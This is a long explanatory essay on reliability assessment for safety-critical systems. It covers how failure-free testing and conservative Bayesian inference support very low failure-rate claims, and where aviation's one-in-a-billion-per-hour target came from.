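# Demonstrating ultra-high reliability: the limits of testing and conservative Bayesian inference

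## Failure rates, test evidence and degrees of belief

Reliability assessment is the branch of engineering that estimates how often a system fails. Engineers apply it to aircraft controls, reactor shutdown systems, railway signals and, more recently, driverless cars. Their most direct evidence is a record of testing or service, and for a safety-critical system the best possible record contains no failures. It is hard to decide how low a failure rate engineers can claim from such a record.

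Modest reliability claims can usually be demonstrated by testing for long enough. This becomes difficult for what Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, call ultrareliability, meaning a failure rate below one in ten million per hour. Some requirements are far stricter. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, mentions 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for aircraft flight control and 10⁻¹² per hour for some railway applications. A rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour means an average of one failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, so certifying such a system requires evidence besides the test record. One way to use such evidence is conservative Bayesian inference, which combines limited prior evidence with failure-free operation and gives the lowest level of confidence that the two together justify.

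### What the numbers measure

A failure rate is the expected number of failures per unit of exposure, such as an hour, a mile or a query. It suits a system that runs continuously, but a reactor protection system may sit idle for a year until something in the plant goes wrong. Engineers therefore describe its reliability by its probability of failure on demand (pfd), the chance that it fails on a randomly chosen request to act. For the software-based protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, the figure was 10⁻³.

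Choosing the unit for a failure rate takes some judgement. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that flight-control failures are most likely at take-off and landing, so a rate per flight may be more sensible than a rate per hour.

Engineers who decline to estimate a failure figure for software still end up using one, usually zero, and a figure that is too low can lead them to spend money on the wrong part of a system. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) gives the example of a system that fails if component C fails, or if a piece of software and its mechanical backup both fail. The backup has a failure figure of 10⁻² and C has 10⁻⁵. If the analyst gives the software an implausibly good figure, say 10⁻³¹, C looks like the weak point and gets all the attention. If the evidence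 only supports 10⁻² for the software, the pair contributes 10⁻⁴, ten times as much as C, and the money should go to the software and its backup instead.

In the definition of pfd, "randomly chosen" means chosen according to the operational profile, the probability distribution of the inputs or conditions that a system meets in use. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) set this out formally in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*. Each possible input either produces a correct output or does not, and the operational profile gives each input a probability. The pfd is the total probability of the inputs on which the program fails.

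The same code can have a different probability of failure on demand (pfd) at different sites. If a program mishandles exactly one kind of request, its pfd is 10⁻⁴ at a site where one request in 10,000 is of that kind, and 10⁻² where one in 100 is. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, gives the example of a company that sells fair coins. The company has tested them indoors, in summer, in still air, but a customer wants to toss them on winter evenings in a windy beer garden. The company can promise only that the results will hold under its test conditions.

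### Fixed faults, unpredictable inputs

Hardware wears out, corrodes and cracks, and it seems natural to describe these failures with probabilities. Software does not degrade in these ways; its design faults are present from the start, and a program that fails on some input will fail on it again whenever exactly the same circumstances recur. Butler and Finelli accept that a program considered by itself is either right or wrong with respect to its specification, and that "reliability" then means nothing.

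Littlewood locates the uncertainty about software failures in the program's inputs, which come from outside it. Nobody knows when an input that triggers a fault will next turn up, so the sequence of failures a user sees is uncertain, although the mechanism by which a fault becomes a failure is deterministic. Faults also differ enormously in how often use triggers them. In data he cites on large IBM systems, about a third of the faults would each cause a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of running.

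A deterministic process can be unpredictable in practice, even to someone who has the code. Ladkin, Thimbleby and Thomas (2024), in *Deterministic v Stochastic Behaviour of Software*, give the example of a pseudo-random number generator. It always returns the same output for the same input, but the only feasible way to find that output is to run it. Uncertainty about which path a program will take is enough for statistics to apply.

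### The Bernoulli and Poisson models

The simplest model for separate demands is the Bernoulli process, a series of trials like tosses of one coin. Each trial ends in success or failure, the chance of failure p is the same every time, and no trial affects another. Statisticians call such trials independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d. (Real systems often break these conditions, sometimes with serious effects on the claim.)

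The chance of surviving one demand is 1 − p. Because the trials are independent, the chances multiply, and the chance of surviving n demands is

(1 − p)^n, which for small p is very close to e^(−pn).

A system with a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of one in a thousand fails, on average, once in a thousand demands. The probability that it completes a thousand demands without failing is 0.999^1000, or about 0.37, so a failure-free run of that length is unremarkable for such a system.

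The matching model for continuous operation is the Poisson process, in which failures arrive at a constant rate λ per hour and the chance of none in t hours is e^(−λt). Both models are memoryless. If the mean time to failure is 1,000 hours, then after 500 hours without a failure the expected wait for the next one is still 1,000 hours. Past success therefore helps predict future failures only when the true rate is unknown, because it is then evidence about that rate.

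The two models are closer than they look. Control software that appears to run continuously actually samples its inputs many times a second, so a rate per hour is just a probability per input multiplied by the number of inputs in an hour. Butler and Finelli do the conversion for a system that reads ten inputs a second and may fail with probability at most 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission:

- Ten hours at ten inputs a second makes 360,000 inputs.
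- Dividing 10⁻⁹ by 360,000 gives a permitted failure probability of about 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input.
- An hour contains 36,000 inputs, so the same requirement is 10⁻¹⁰ per hour.

All three figures describe the same requirement, so a small probability of failure is hard to interpret without knowing the period or number of uses it covers.

### The dispute over randomness

Some experienced engineers reject the use of failure rates for software. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, recall software experts insisting, some thirty years earlier, that software fails systematically and that reliability figures for it are meaningless. Standards still differ on the question. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, includes tables showing how much failure-free operation supports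 each reliability claim. According to DO-178C, the aviation software standard, developing software to a given level does not give it a failure rate.

Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, argue against assuming that a program has the same probability p of failing on every run. One of their examples is a program that adds one to a 16-bit counter each time it runs and gives a wrong output when the counter wraps round to zero. It works 65,535 times in a row, making an observer steadily more confident, and is then certain to fail on the next run. Another is a program that mishandles 29 February. Started on 1 March 2016, it would have run without failure for 35,040 hours by 28 February 2020 and failed the following day. They add that running a million copies for an hour each is no substitute for running one copy for a million hours. They conclude that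 the Bernoulli model of software failure is "fundamentally flawed", though they accept it for special cases such as a simple interlock with no memory.

The replies came within months. Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, separate three complaints: that people misuse the model, that the model does not fit, and that there is too little evidence to support the claim. The leap-year case is misuse. The date is an input, so a fair test has to sample the dates on which the program will run, and leaving them out is a textbook mistake. Ladkin addresses the counter example and objects that Daniels and Tudor never say what a trial is. A proper trial has a known starting state, a triggering input and an outcome, and if the engineers reset the memory before each trial, the counter cannot carry anything over. Reactor protection systems come close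 to this, because demands on them may be a year apart and many of the systems return to a fixed initial state after each demand.

This refutes the claim that the model is flawed in principle, but only by narrowing the class of systems the model covers, as its defenders acknowledge. Ladkin and Littlewood concede that little, if any, safety-related software is literally memoryless, though they show that some software with memory can still qualify, for instance if everything that arrives between two resets is treated as a single long input. They also describe a client who has logs of about 100 million failure-free hours on a real-time operating system and wants to read a reliability figure off the table. They turn the client down because one "trial" of an operating system lasts from start-up to shut-down. Practically no such sequence of inputs happens twice, so the client has no plausible way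 to show that future use will match the logs.

Daniels and Tudor seem to have the stronger argument about the million copies wherever there is no reset. Ladkin answers that a million trials on one copy and one trial on each of a million copies are the same experiment, which is true when each trial starts afresh. But if software slowly fills its memory, no number of one-hour runs will show what happens in the second hour.

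The remaining dispute is narrower than its language suggests. In *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)* (2015), a message to a system-safety mailing list, Littlewood quotes Tudor's remark that the environment is random rather than the software, and answers "Exactly." The disagreement is now about how often real systems meet the conditions, which has to be settled system by system.

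### Confidence and belief

The formula (1 − p)^n gives the chance of a clean record when p is known. An assessor has to infer p from the clean record. The two established methods for doing this are used to answer different questions.

The frequentist approach produces a confidence level. Bishop and colleagues give the standard example: after 4,602 demands without a failure, one can claim a pfd below 10⁻³ with 99% confidence. A system with a pfd of exactly 10⁻³ would survive that many demands only about one time in a hundred, and a worse system less often still. (At 95% confidence, the bound after n failure-free demands is about 3/n.) The 99% describes the test procedure. A regulator who accepts only systems that pass this test will wrongly accept a given bad system about 1% of the time at most. This does not mean that 99% of the accepted systems are good, because if manufacturers submitted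 only bad systems, every accepted system would be bad.

Bayesian inference gives a probability that the claim itself is true. The assessor starts with a prior, a probability distribution describing belief about the failure rate before seeing the operating evidence. Bayes' theorem then weights each candidate rate by how probable the evidence would be at that rate, which gives the posterior, the belief after seeing the evidence. Bishop and colleagues distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty is in the world: even when the pfd is known, nobody can say which demand will fail. Epistemic uncertainty is the assessor's doubt about the pfd, and priors and posteriors describe this kind.

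A toy case shows the mechanics. Suppose only two values are possible: the system is either good, with a pfd of 10⁻⁴, or poor, with a pfd of 10⁻³. An assessor thinks them equally likely and then watches 1,000 demands go by without a failure. A good system would manage that with probability 0.905 and a poor one with probability 0.368. The posterior probability that the system is good is

(0.5 × 0.905) / (0.5 × 0.905 + 0.5 × 0.368) = 0.71.

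Belief has moved from 50% to 71%. The table repeats the sum for more sceptical assessors and for the longer test of 4,602 demands.

| Prior belief that the system is good | After 1,000 clean demands | After 4,602 clean demands |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 71% | 98% |
| 10% | 21% | 88% |
| 1% | 2% | 39% |

The right-hand column shows the result of the test that gives 99% confidence. After this test, an assessor who began with serious doubts still rationally believes that the system is probably poor.

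People often confuse the two meanings. Ladkin and Littlewood themselves explain 95% confidence as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the claim is true, which is a statement of belief and needs a prior. The confusion is easy to miss in this example because an assessor who starts by treating every pfd between 0 and 1 as equally likely also reaches 99% after 4,602 clean demands. An assessor with that prior places almost all their doubt on very unreliable systems, which a short test would expose, even though the prior seems cautious. The sceptic in the table places the doubt at a pfd only just high enough to matter, which is harder to rule out by testing.

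Littlewood and Strigini prefer the Bayesian approach because it gives a probability for the event people care about, such as the system surviving its next year. The approach requires a prior distribution, however, and Bishop and colleagues report that experts find it hard to state even one or two points of one. A claim about reliability is never certain, so Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, pair the claim with a degree of confidence in it, since "better than 10⁻⁴" is of little use alone.

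### Being reliable and being shown to be reliable

A system's failure rate does not depend on the evidence about it. According to Bishop and colleagues, the protection software at Sizewell B originally needed a pfd no worse than 10⁻⁴, but the industry's experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant's safety case found that 10⁻³ would be enough, and the regulators accepted that figure on the strength of the development process and extensive analysis of the code. Statistically representative tests supported 10⁻³ with high confidence only after licensing, and they did not make the software any more reliable.

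The gap widens as the target gets stricter. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that even if good practice did produce an ultra-reliable system, "we would not know of our achievement" until after a very great deal of operational use. Strigini (2025) observes in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that expensive analyses done beforehand to support claims of very small accident probabilities are often wrong.

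Civil aviation is the usual counterexample. Daniels and Tudor note that in nearly thirty years nobody has traced the loss of an airliner in passenger service to software that was developed under DO-178B or its successor and failed to implement its requirements. This excludes the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in which the software met its requirements but the requirements were unsafe. Littlewood and Strigini agree that the record is extraordinarily impressive and that some of these systems may well have reached ultra-high reliability. But the evidence comes from an enormous number of flight hours, and regulators had to decide before the aircraft had flown them.

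## Where the one-in-a-billion target in aviation came from

To judge an airliner in advance, regulators set numerical limits for the manufacturer's analysis to meet. The best known, 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, applies to each catastrophic failure condition separately. A failure condition is the effect on an aircraft of one or more system failures. Regulators had earlier arrived at a limit for all of an aircraft's systems together, 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, which is a hundred times looser.

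### Dividing up an accident rate

The derivation is short and still in print. EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, a page of rules from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, includes the guidance on paragraph 25.1309, where the agency reasons as follows:

- Historically, operational and airframe-related causes led to about one serious accident per million flight hours, a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour.
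- Failure conditions in the aircraft's systems accounted for about a tenth of these accidents, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. New designs should do no worse.
- Nobody can check that total until engineers have analysed every system on the aircraft numerically. The regulators therefore assumed about a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share: 10⁻⁷ / 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour.

EASA itself says the figure of one hundred was assumed "arbitrarily". The same word appears in an older European text, *System Design and Analysis*, from EASA's predecessor, the Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA).

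The choice matters because the total scales with it. If an aircraft had 1,000 such conditions, each just meeting its limit, its systems could cause a serious accident once in a million hours, which was the historical rate for all the causes in the first step. With 20 conditions, the total would be 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. In practice, many conditions are probably well below their limits, which would make the total lower.

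Regulators started from a fairly modest target of 10⁻⁷, which required new designs roughly to match the record of aircraft already in service. The target became extreme only when they divided it by a hundred, to 10⁻⁹. The derivation does not take into account what a manufacturer could demonstrate by testing.

### From Concorde to the present rules

The early work was British. In *Reliability, safety and civil aviation*, Tait (1994) writes that civil aviation played a particularly important part in developing modern reliability methods, which use statistics to predict failures. Tait cites requirements for automatic landing that the Air Registration Board, then Britain's airworthiness body, issued in November 1961. Tait also cites the board's 1969 proposal for assessing the airworthiness of systems and a supersonic transport standard from July 1969.

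An appendix to *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's current guidance, describes how the number originated. For Concorde, the British authorities limited all catastrophic failure conditions together to 10⁻⁷ per hour. They set no figure for individual conditions because their fail-safe philosophy already ruled out any design in which a single failure could foreseeably be catastrophic, however unlikely that failure was. During certification, they found that adding up every hazard was onerous and somewhat impractical. They assumed that there were no more than a hundred catastrophic conditions, allotted 10⁻⁹ per hour to each, and put this into the British Civil Airworthiness Requirements. This saved labour because engineers could now judge one system without waiting for the analysis of all the others.

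American regulations had contained qualitative safety criteria since 1970. The FAA adopted the British numbers in 1982 in an advisory circular, a document describing acceptable ways to comply with a rule. It revised the circular as AC 25.1309-1A, *System Design and Analysis* (1988). According to MathPages' *Normalized Average Probability*, the numerical guidance in both versions consisted of two ambiguous sentences with no supporting rationale.

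The present American rule dates from August 2024, when the FAA published *System Safety Assessments* (2024) and, three days later, the new circular, AC 25.1309-1B. The rule brings American requirements closer to the European ones and treats hidden failures more strictly, but the 10⁻⁹ figure remains. The FAA says it kept the Concorde values because safety in service remains acceptable. It also warns that these values are not accident-rate goals, and that a calculated 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience indicates that the failure condition can occur.

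### What the figure means for a fleet

The regulations set the target in words: a catastrophic failure condition must be "extremely improbable". The guidance interprets this to mean that nobody anticipates it during the entire operational life of all aircraft of one type. E. Lloyd and W. Tye connect those words to the number in *Systematic Safety*, a 1982 book from Britain's Civil Aviation Authority. Ladkin (2024) quotes the passage in *Difference between software reliability and astrology*, a message to a system-safety mailing list. Lloyd and Tye imagine 100 aircraft of a type, each flying 3,000 hours a year. If the type has 100 possible catastrophic effects, each with a probability of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, one of them might occur once in 30-odd years, which they consider close to "virtually never".

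The computer scientist John Rushby reads the number in a similar way, but starts from the fleet:

100 aircraft × 3,000 hours a year × 33 years = 9.9 million hours, or about 10⁷.

Suppose that hazard analysis finds ten potentially catastrophic failures in each of ten subsystems. If none of these hundred failures is to be expected in the life of the fleet, each can have a probability of at most about 10⁻⁹ per hour. This version doesn't use accident statistics, but it still assumes a hundred possible failures, and it also assumes a fleet size.

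At a combined rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, the expected number of catastrophic failures in 10⁷ hours is one, so "none expected" is slightly optimistic. Under the Poisson model, the chance of having none is e⁻¹, or about 37%. For any one of the hundred conditions, the expected number is 0.01, so the chance that it occurs in that time is about 1%. "Extremely improbable" therefore describes each condition separately much better than all hundred together.

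Fleets have also grown. Littlewood and Strigini put the chance of at least one such failure at about 0.1 for 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and do not think this unreasonable for one critical system among many. Ladkin counts between 11,000 and 12,000 Boeing 737s delivered, and a similar number of Airbus A320s. If 10,000 aircraft flew at Lloyd and Tye's rate for 33 years, they would accumulate about a billion hours. A single failure condition at exactly 10⁻⁹ per hour would then occur about once on average, so it would no longer fit the description "not anticipated".

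The FAA acknowledges part of this difficulty. It wants no extremely improbable condition to occur on any airliner covered by the standard, but it can judge only one type certificate application at a time. It asks the applicant for a sufficiently conservative case covering the whole life of that aircraft type.

### Severity classes

The 10⁻⁹ limit is the strictest on a scale that requires worse effects to be rarer. The 2024 circular divides effects into five classes, and EASA's scheme has the same five.

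| Class of failure condition | Typical effect | Required likelihood | Average probability per flight hour, on the order of |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No requirement | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some physical discomfort | Probable | 10⁻³ or less (reference only) |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possible injuries | Remote | 10⁻⁵ or less |
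| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, serious or fatal injury to a few people | Extremely remote | 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 10⁻⁹ or less |

Here, "on the order of" means that the FAA may accept a result up to three times the limit for the two most severe classes, so a calculated value of 3 × 10⁻⁹ could be acceptable for a catastrophic condition.

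Engineers normally calculate the average probability per flight hour by dividing the probability of the failure condition on a typical flight by the length of that flight. MathPages gives the example of a system that is dangerous only in the first half hour of a flight, at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, so the risk per flight is 10⁻⁸. The average is 10⁻⁹ per hour for a ten-hour flight, which meets the limit, but 5 × 10⁻⁹ for a two-hour flight, which does not. Passengers face the same risk on either flight. To deal with this, the 2024 circular tells applicants to divide the risk per flight by one hour whenever a failure condition belongs to a particular phase of flight. The result is then 10⁻⁸ per hour for both flights, which exceeds the limit.

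### How manufacturers argue that they comply

Manufacturers cannot test an aircraft for a billion hours, so they make their case mainly through analysis. They begin with a functional hazard assessment, in which engineers consider what would happen if each function of the aircraft and its systems failed or malfunctioned, and assign each failure a severity class. The class determines how improbable the failure must be and how much analysis the regulator will expect. For a very simple and conventional installation, engineering judgement and a good service record may be enough without any calculation, even if the failure is classed as catastrophic.

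Engineers analyse complex systems in two ways. In a failure modes and effects analysis, they start with the parts and work out how each could fail and what would happen to the aircraft if it did. In a fault tree, they start with the catastrophe and work down to the combinations of component failures that could cause it. They add the probabilities where any one of several failures would be enough (a close approximation when these are small), and multiply them where several independent failures must happen together.

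The multiplication is how ordinary equipment can reach extraordinary figures. MathPages compares four designs for a ten-hour flight, all with the same chance of losing the function, which works out at about one in a billion per flight:

- With a single component, that component may fail at a rate of only 10⁻¹⁰ per hour.
- With two components that must both fail, each may fail at about 3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour.
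- With three, the permitted rate is 10⁻⁴ per hour.
- With four, it is more than 5 × 10⁻⁴ per hour.

Engineers can readily measure the failure rate of a component that fails once in 10,000 hours. They can then calculate the rate of a once-in-a-billion-hours event from measured component rates, without having to observe the event itself.

The calculation depends heavily on components failing independently. Three components that each fail at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour each have a 10⁻³ chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is (10⁻³)³ = 10⁻⁹. But if one failure in a hundred has a cause that disables all three at once, the chance of losing the function is at least 10⁻² × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁵ per flight, ten thousand times higher. Such causes include a localised fire, a lost power supply, a faulty sensor that feeds several systems and a mistake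 in a shared design. If an applicant cannot show that a set of failures is independent, the FAA treats the set as a single failure, and no single failure may be catastrophic, whatever its probability.

Hidden failures also weaken redundancy, because an aircraft whose backup has stopped working unnoticed may be one further failure from disaster. EASA sets extra limits where two failures would together be catastrophic and one of them could stay hidden for more than one flight. The probability that the hidden failure is present must not exceed 1 in 1,000, and the other failure must be remote, at about 10⁻⁵ per hour or less. A backup that fails at 10⁻⁵ per hour meets the first limit only if someone checks it at least every 100 hours. The two limits multiply to 10⁻⁸ per hour, so the manufacturer still has to meet the 10⁻⁹ requirement separately.

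Regulators treat the resulting figures as approximate. The FAA admits that component data are rarely exact enough for an accurate estimate, and applicants must allow for this conservatively. Engineers also cannot feasibly analyse every part of a modern microcircuit, so they may analyse functions instead and assume, for example, that every way a unit can fail produces the condition they are worried about.

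A clean service record is not sufficient evidence when a single failure would be catastrophic. The FAA wrote in 1988 that experience without that failure may be extensive, "but it can never be enough". The applicant needs an argument so plain that any knowledgeable person would conclude that the failure would not happen.

### Software and development assurance

This calculation excludes software faults. The FAA explained in the 1988 circular that it is not feasible to assess the number or kinds of software errors that remain after development and testing. The European text of the period has the same exclusion, so Littlewood and Strigini quote the aviation requirement as 10⁻⁹ "excluding software faults". A fault tree for a computerised flight control system may therefore give a figure of 10⁻⁹ on the tacit assumption that the software is correct. Ashmore criticises this habit of giving software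 a failure probability of zero.

The one-in-a-billion target also excludes human error. Both agencies consider it currently infeasible to assign probabilities to mistakes by crews and maintenance staff. Instead, they ask whether people will recognise the problem and can reasonably be expected to respond correctly and in time.

For software and complex electronics, regulators rely on development assurance, which is planned, systematic work meant to give adequate confidence that the developers have found and corrected errors in requirements, design and implementation. The developers write down what the system must do, check that these requirements are complete and correct, and verify that the finished product meets them. The FAA recommends this approach where exhaustive testing is impossible because nobody can determine all the system's states, or impractical because it would take too many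 tests.

The severity class determines how rigorous the work must be. DO-178C assigns software a level according to the failure condition it could cause or contribute to: catastrophic (A), hazardous (B), major (C), minor (D) or no safety effect (E). At level C, the tests must exercise every statement in the program. At level A, they must also show that each condition within a decision can by itself change the decision's outcome.

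EASA distinguishes the level for a function, such as braking, from the level for an item that helps perform it, such as software. It also lets applicants take the independent development of functions or items into account when they assign levels, although separately written programs do not necessarily fail independently.

For a catastrophic failure condition, then, the hardware must meet a calculated 10⁻⁹ for random failures and the software must meet level A. The two scales run in parallel, but the derivation of the 10⁻⁹ does not show that level A software fails less than once in a billion hours, and DO-178C does not claim that it does. Littlewood and Strigini object that it is unreasonable to exempt software from a numerical target wherever engineers otherwise treat risk quantitatively. Their logic seems right, since the aircraft depends on both the hardware and the software. The regulators'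 best answer is that, in practice, they had no credible way to calculate a software figure and the safety record under their rules has been good.

### Targets in other fields

Aviation's reliability figures have spread beyond large airliners. The International Federation of Airworthiness reports that EASA plans to apply 10⁻⁹ to electric vertical take-off aircraft carrying passengers over congested areas, although that figure rests on a guess that large airliners have a hundred failure conditions. The most demanding level of IEC 61508 requires an average of more than 100 million operating hours between failures. *Difference between software reliability and astrology* (Daniels, 2024) reproduces an exchange in which Ladkin explains that the standard's powers of ten come from aerospace regulation and that no theory dictates them.

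Other targets use different measures or are stricter. Littlewood and Strigini cite a key computer system in an American air traffic control programme that could be unavailable for at most one ten-millionth of the time, or about three seconds a year. Their most extreme example is a safety-critical processor for urban trains, with a required failure probability below 10⁻¹² per hour, a thousand times stricter than the aviation limit. If 10,000 such processors ran day and night at exactly that rate, together they would average one failure in about 11,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini do not think the difficulty of validating such requirements makes them meaningless.

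## What a run of tests without failure shows: the rule of three

To check a reliability target by testing, an engineer has to turn a run of tests without failure into an upper bound on the failure rate. The usual method is the rule of three, which says that after n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the probability of failure is about 3/n. The bound is therefore about 1 in 100 after 300 trials without a failure, and 1 in 1,000 after 3,000.

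### Deriving the bound

A system that fails with probability p on each trial gets through n trials without failing with probability (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the less likely a clean record becomes. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that probability has dropped to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 = −2.996.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 2.996/n, which rounds to 3/n. For 99% confidence, the right-hand side of the first equation is 0.01, whose logarithm is −4.605, so the bound is about 4.61/n.

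| Upper bound on p | Clean trials for 95% confidence | Clean trials for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3.00 million | 4.61 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3.00 billion | 4.61 billion |

Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% takes about 50% more trials, but making the bound ten times lower takes ten times as many. The same constants apply to continuous operation, where the 95% bound on the failure rate λ after t hours without failure is 3.00/t. The bottom row therefore also gives the hours without failure needed for aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

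The approximation is rough with few trials, but it errs on the safe side because the exact bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), is always lower.

| Clean trials | 3/n | Exact 95% bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 (impossible) | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| 30 | 0.100 | 0.095 |
| 100 | 0.0300 | 0.0295 |

### A rule for doctors

The rule became well known through medicine. Hanley and Lippman-Hand published *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* in 1983 for doctors faced with results such as a surgical record that was still perfect. By 1995, endoscopic surgery was booming, and some surgeons were reporting series of operations with no deaths or even no complications. Surgeons in Cologne thought their colleagues needed reminding of the rule, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it for series of more than 30 patients.

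*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) revisits an example from the 1983 paper. Radiologists have long used a contrast agent that causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. None of the first 167 patients given a new agent has such a reaction. The rule gives an upper bound of 3/167, or 1.8%, which is twelve times the known risk of the old agent. If the new agent were as risky as the old one, there would still be a 78% chance that none of 167 patients would react, so the result is almost no evidence about which is safer. To show with 95% confidence that the new agent is no riskier, doctors would need about 2,000 patients without a reaction.

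The 1.8% is the highest risk reasonably consistent with the record, but both it and the observed rate of zero are poor guesses at the actual risk. Winkler and colleagues describe a case in which either kind of estimate would have misled a family. The newborn daughter of one of them was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The disorder affects about one baby in 250,000. If the test's false-positive rate were zero, she would certainly have had it. With the upper bound of 3/13,000 as the false-positive rate, the chance that she had it was about 2%. The three statisticians consulted medical experts, settled on a rate of 1 in 14,000, and got about 5%. Using an upper bound for one quantity can therefore make the estimate of another too optimistic.

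### When the record contains failures

A test with a failure in it can still support a claim, but it has to be longer. The reasoning is the same as before: find the rate at which a record this good or better would have a probability of only 5%. With one failure in t hours, "this good or better" means no failures or one. Under the Poisson model, if m stands for λt, the expected number of failures, the equation is

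e^(−m) × (1 + m) = 0.05,

which gives m = 4.74. The upper bound on the rate is then 4.74/t.

| Failures observed | Constant for 95% | Constant for 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 4.61 |
| 1 | 4.74 | 6.64 |
| 2 | 6.30 | 8.41 |

To demonstrate a rate below one in a thousand per hour with 95% confidence, a team therefore needs about 3,000 hours with no failures, 4,740 with one or 6,300 with two. *The Math Behind Proven in Use*, from Analog Devices, gives the formula for any number of failures, f. The hours needed are half the 95% value of the chi-squared distribution with 2f + 2 degrees of freedom, which a spreadsheet can calculate, divided by the target rate. With ten or more failures, the paper adds, dividing failures by hours gives a good estimate of the rate. Ten failures in 100 million hours give an estimate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, and the 95% upper bound is only 1.7 times that.

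All of this assumes that the system stays the same throughout. In safety-critical work it usually changes, because developers have to remove any fault that a failure reveals.

### Fixing the fault and starting again

In *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, Littlewood and Wright (1997) considered what a regulator should require if the software fails during a test that was meant to be failure-free. They took up the problem after discussions about the protection software of a nuclear reactor. The utility had offered to show a pfd below 10⁻³ by running about 5,000 simulated demands without a failure.

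If the testers left the fault in and kept testing, 6,636 demands with a single failure would support the claim at 99% confidence. But no regulator would license a reactor system with a known fault. A repaired program is strictly a new program, and the earlier demands did not test it. The regulator's natural response is to discard the earlier results and ask for the original 4,603 demands again. This looks cautious because it gives the developers no credit for the demands that succeeded before the failure.

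Littlewood and Wright point out that restarting the test after a failure ignores that failure. An early failure is some evidence of poor workmanship, so a regulator who disregards it is being too lenient. Restarting also gives a bad system more chances, and with enough of them it would eventually pass even if nobody repaired it. For example, a system with a pfd of exactly 10⁻³ has a 1% chance of passing the test on any one attempt, but a 9.6% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

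Alternatively, they keep the whole record, failures included, and assume that the repair made no difference. One failure then raises the requirement to 6,635 total demands. If it came on the 1,000th demand, the repaired system must complete another 5,635 without failing, which is more than the original test required. If it came on the 4,602nd, another 2,033 are enough. Restarting the count is therefore more lenient if the failure comes before demand 2,033 and stricter if it comes later.

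Nobody knows how much the removed fault contributed to the failure rate, and it may have been very little, so there is reason to give no credit for the repair, even if that seems harsh. The weakness of Littlewood and Wright's model is that it leaves out, as they admit, the possibility that a repair introduces a new fault worse than the old one. An assessor worried about both problems could require whichever test is longer, the fresh one or the one that counts the earlier failure.

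They prefer to state the requirement as a high enough probability that the system will survive a given number of future demands. Asking for 99% confidence that it will survive the next 46 demands leads to the same initial test of 4,602 demands, but a failure now always makes the next test longer than the original. Even a failure on the last demand leaves another 4,627 to complete.

### Why the stopping rule comes first

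A confidence level describes the test procedure, so it depends on what the testers would have done if the results had been different. Suppose a team plans to stop after 3,000 hours if nothing has failed. After a failure, it decides to continue to 4,740 hours, and after a second failure to 6,300, using the right constant from the table each time. A system with a failure rate of exactly one in a thousand per hour then has three chances to pass, and it passes about 9.4% of the time instead of 5%. Each bound would be correct if the team had committed to that test length in advance.

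In this model, the reason for stopping the tests does not affect a Bayesian analysis, because the posterior depends only on the prior and the numbers of demands and failures. The analyst has to justify the prior instead of the stopping rule.

The order of the tests can also matter. In the reactor case, it was convenient to run the demands in batches, one type of accident at a time. A team working this way has to finish the whole set rather than stop at the first failure and count the demands so far, because those demands are not a random sample of what the system will meet.

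### What a uniform prior assumes

An assessor who claims no prior knowledge usually chooses a uniform prior, with every pfd between 0 and 1 equally likely. After n demands without failure, the posterior probability that the pfd exceeds some value p is (1 − p)^(n+1). Setting this to 0.05 gives the equation at the start of the derivation with n + 1 in place of n, so the Bayesian bound is about 3/(n + 1). Littlewood and Wright prove that, however many failures occur, the Bayesian needs exactly one demand fewer than the frequentist to support the same bound.

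An assessor with a uniform prior starts out thinking it as likely as not that the system fails on more than half of all demands, so the prior is not neutral, although this close agreement can make it look that way. The prior probability that the pfd is below 10⁻³ is one in a thousand, and that it is below 10⁻⁹, one in a billion. If the assessor learned that the pfd was below 10⁻³, they would be 90% sure that it was above 10⁻⁴. Few people who have looked at a carefully built protection system hold beliefs like these.

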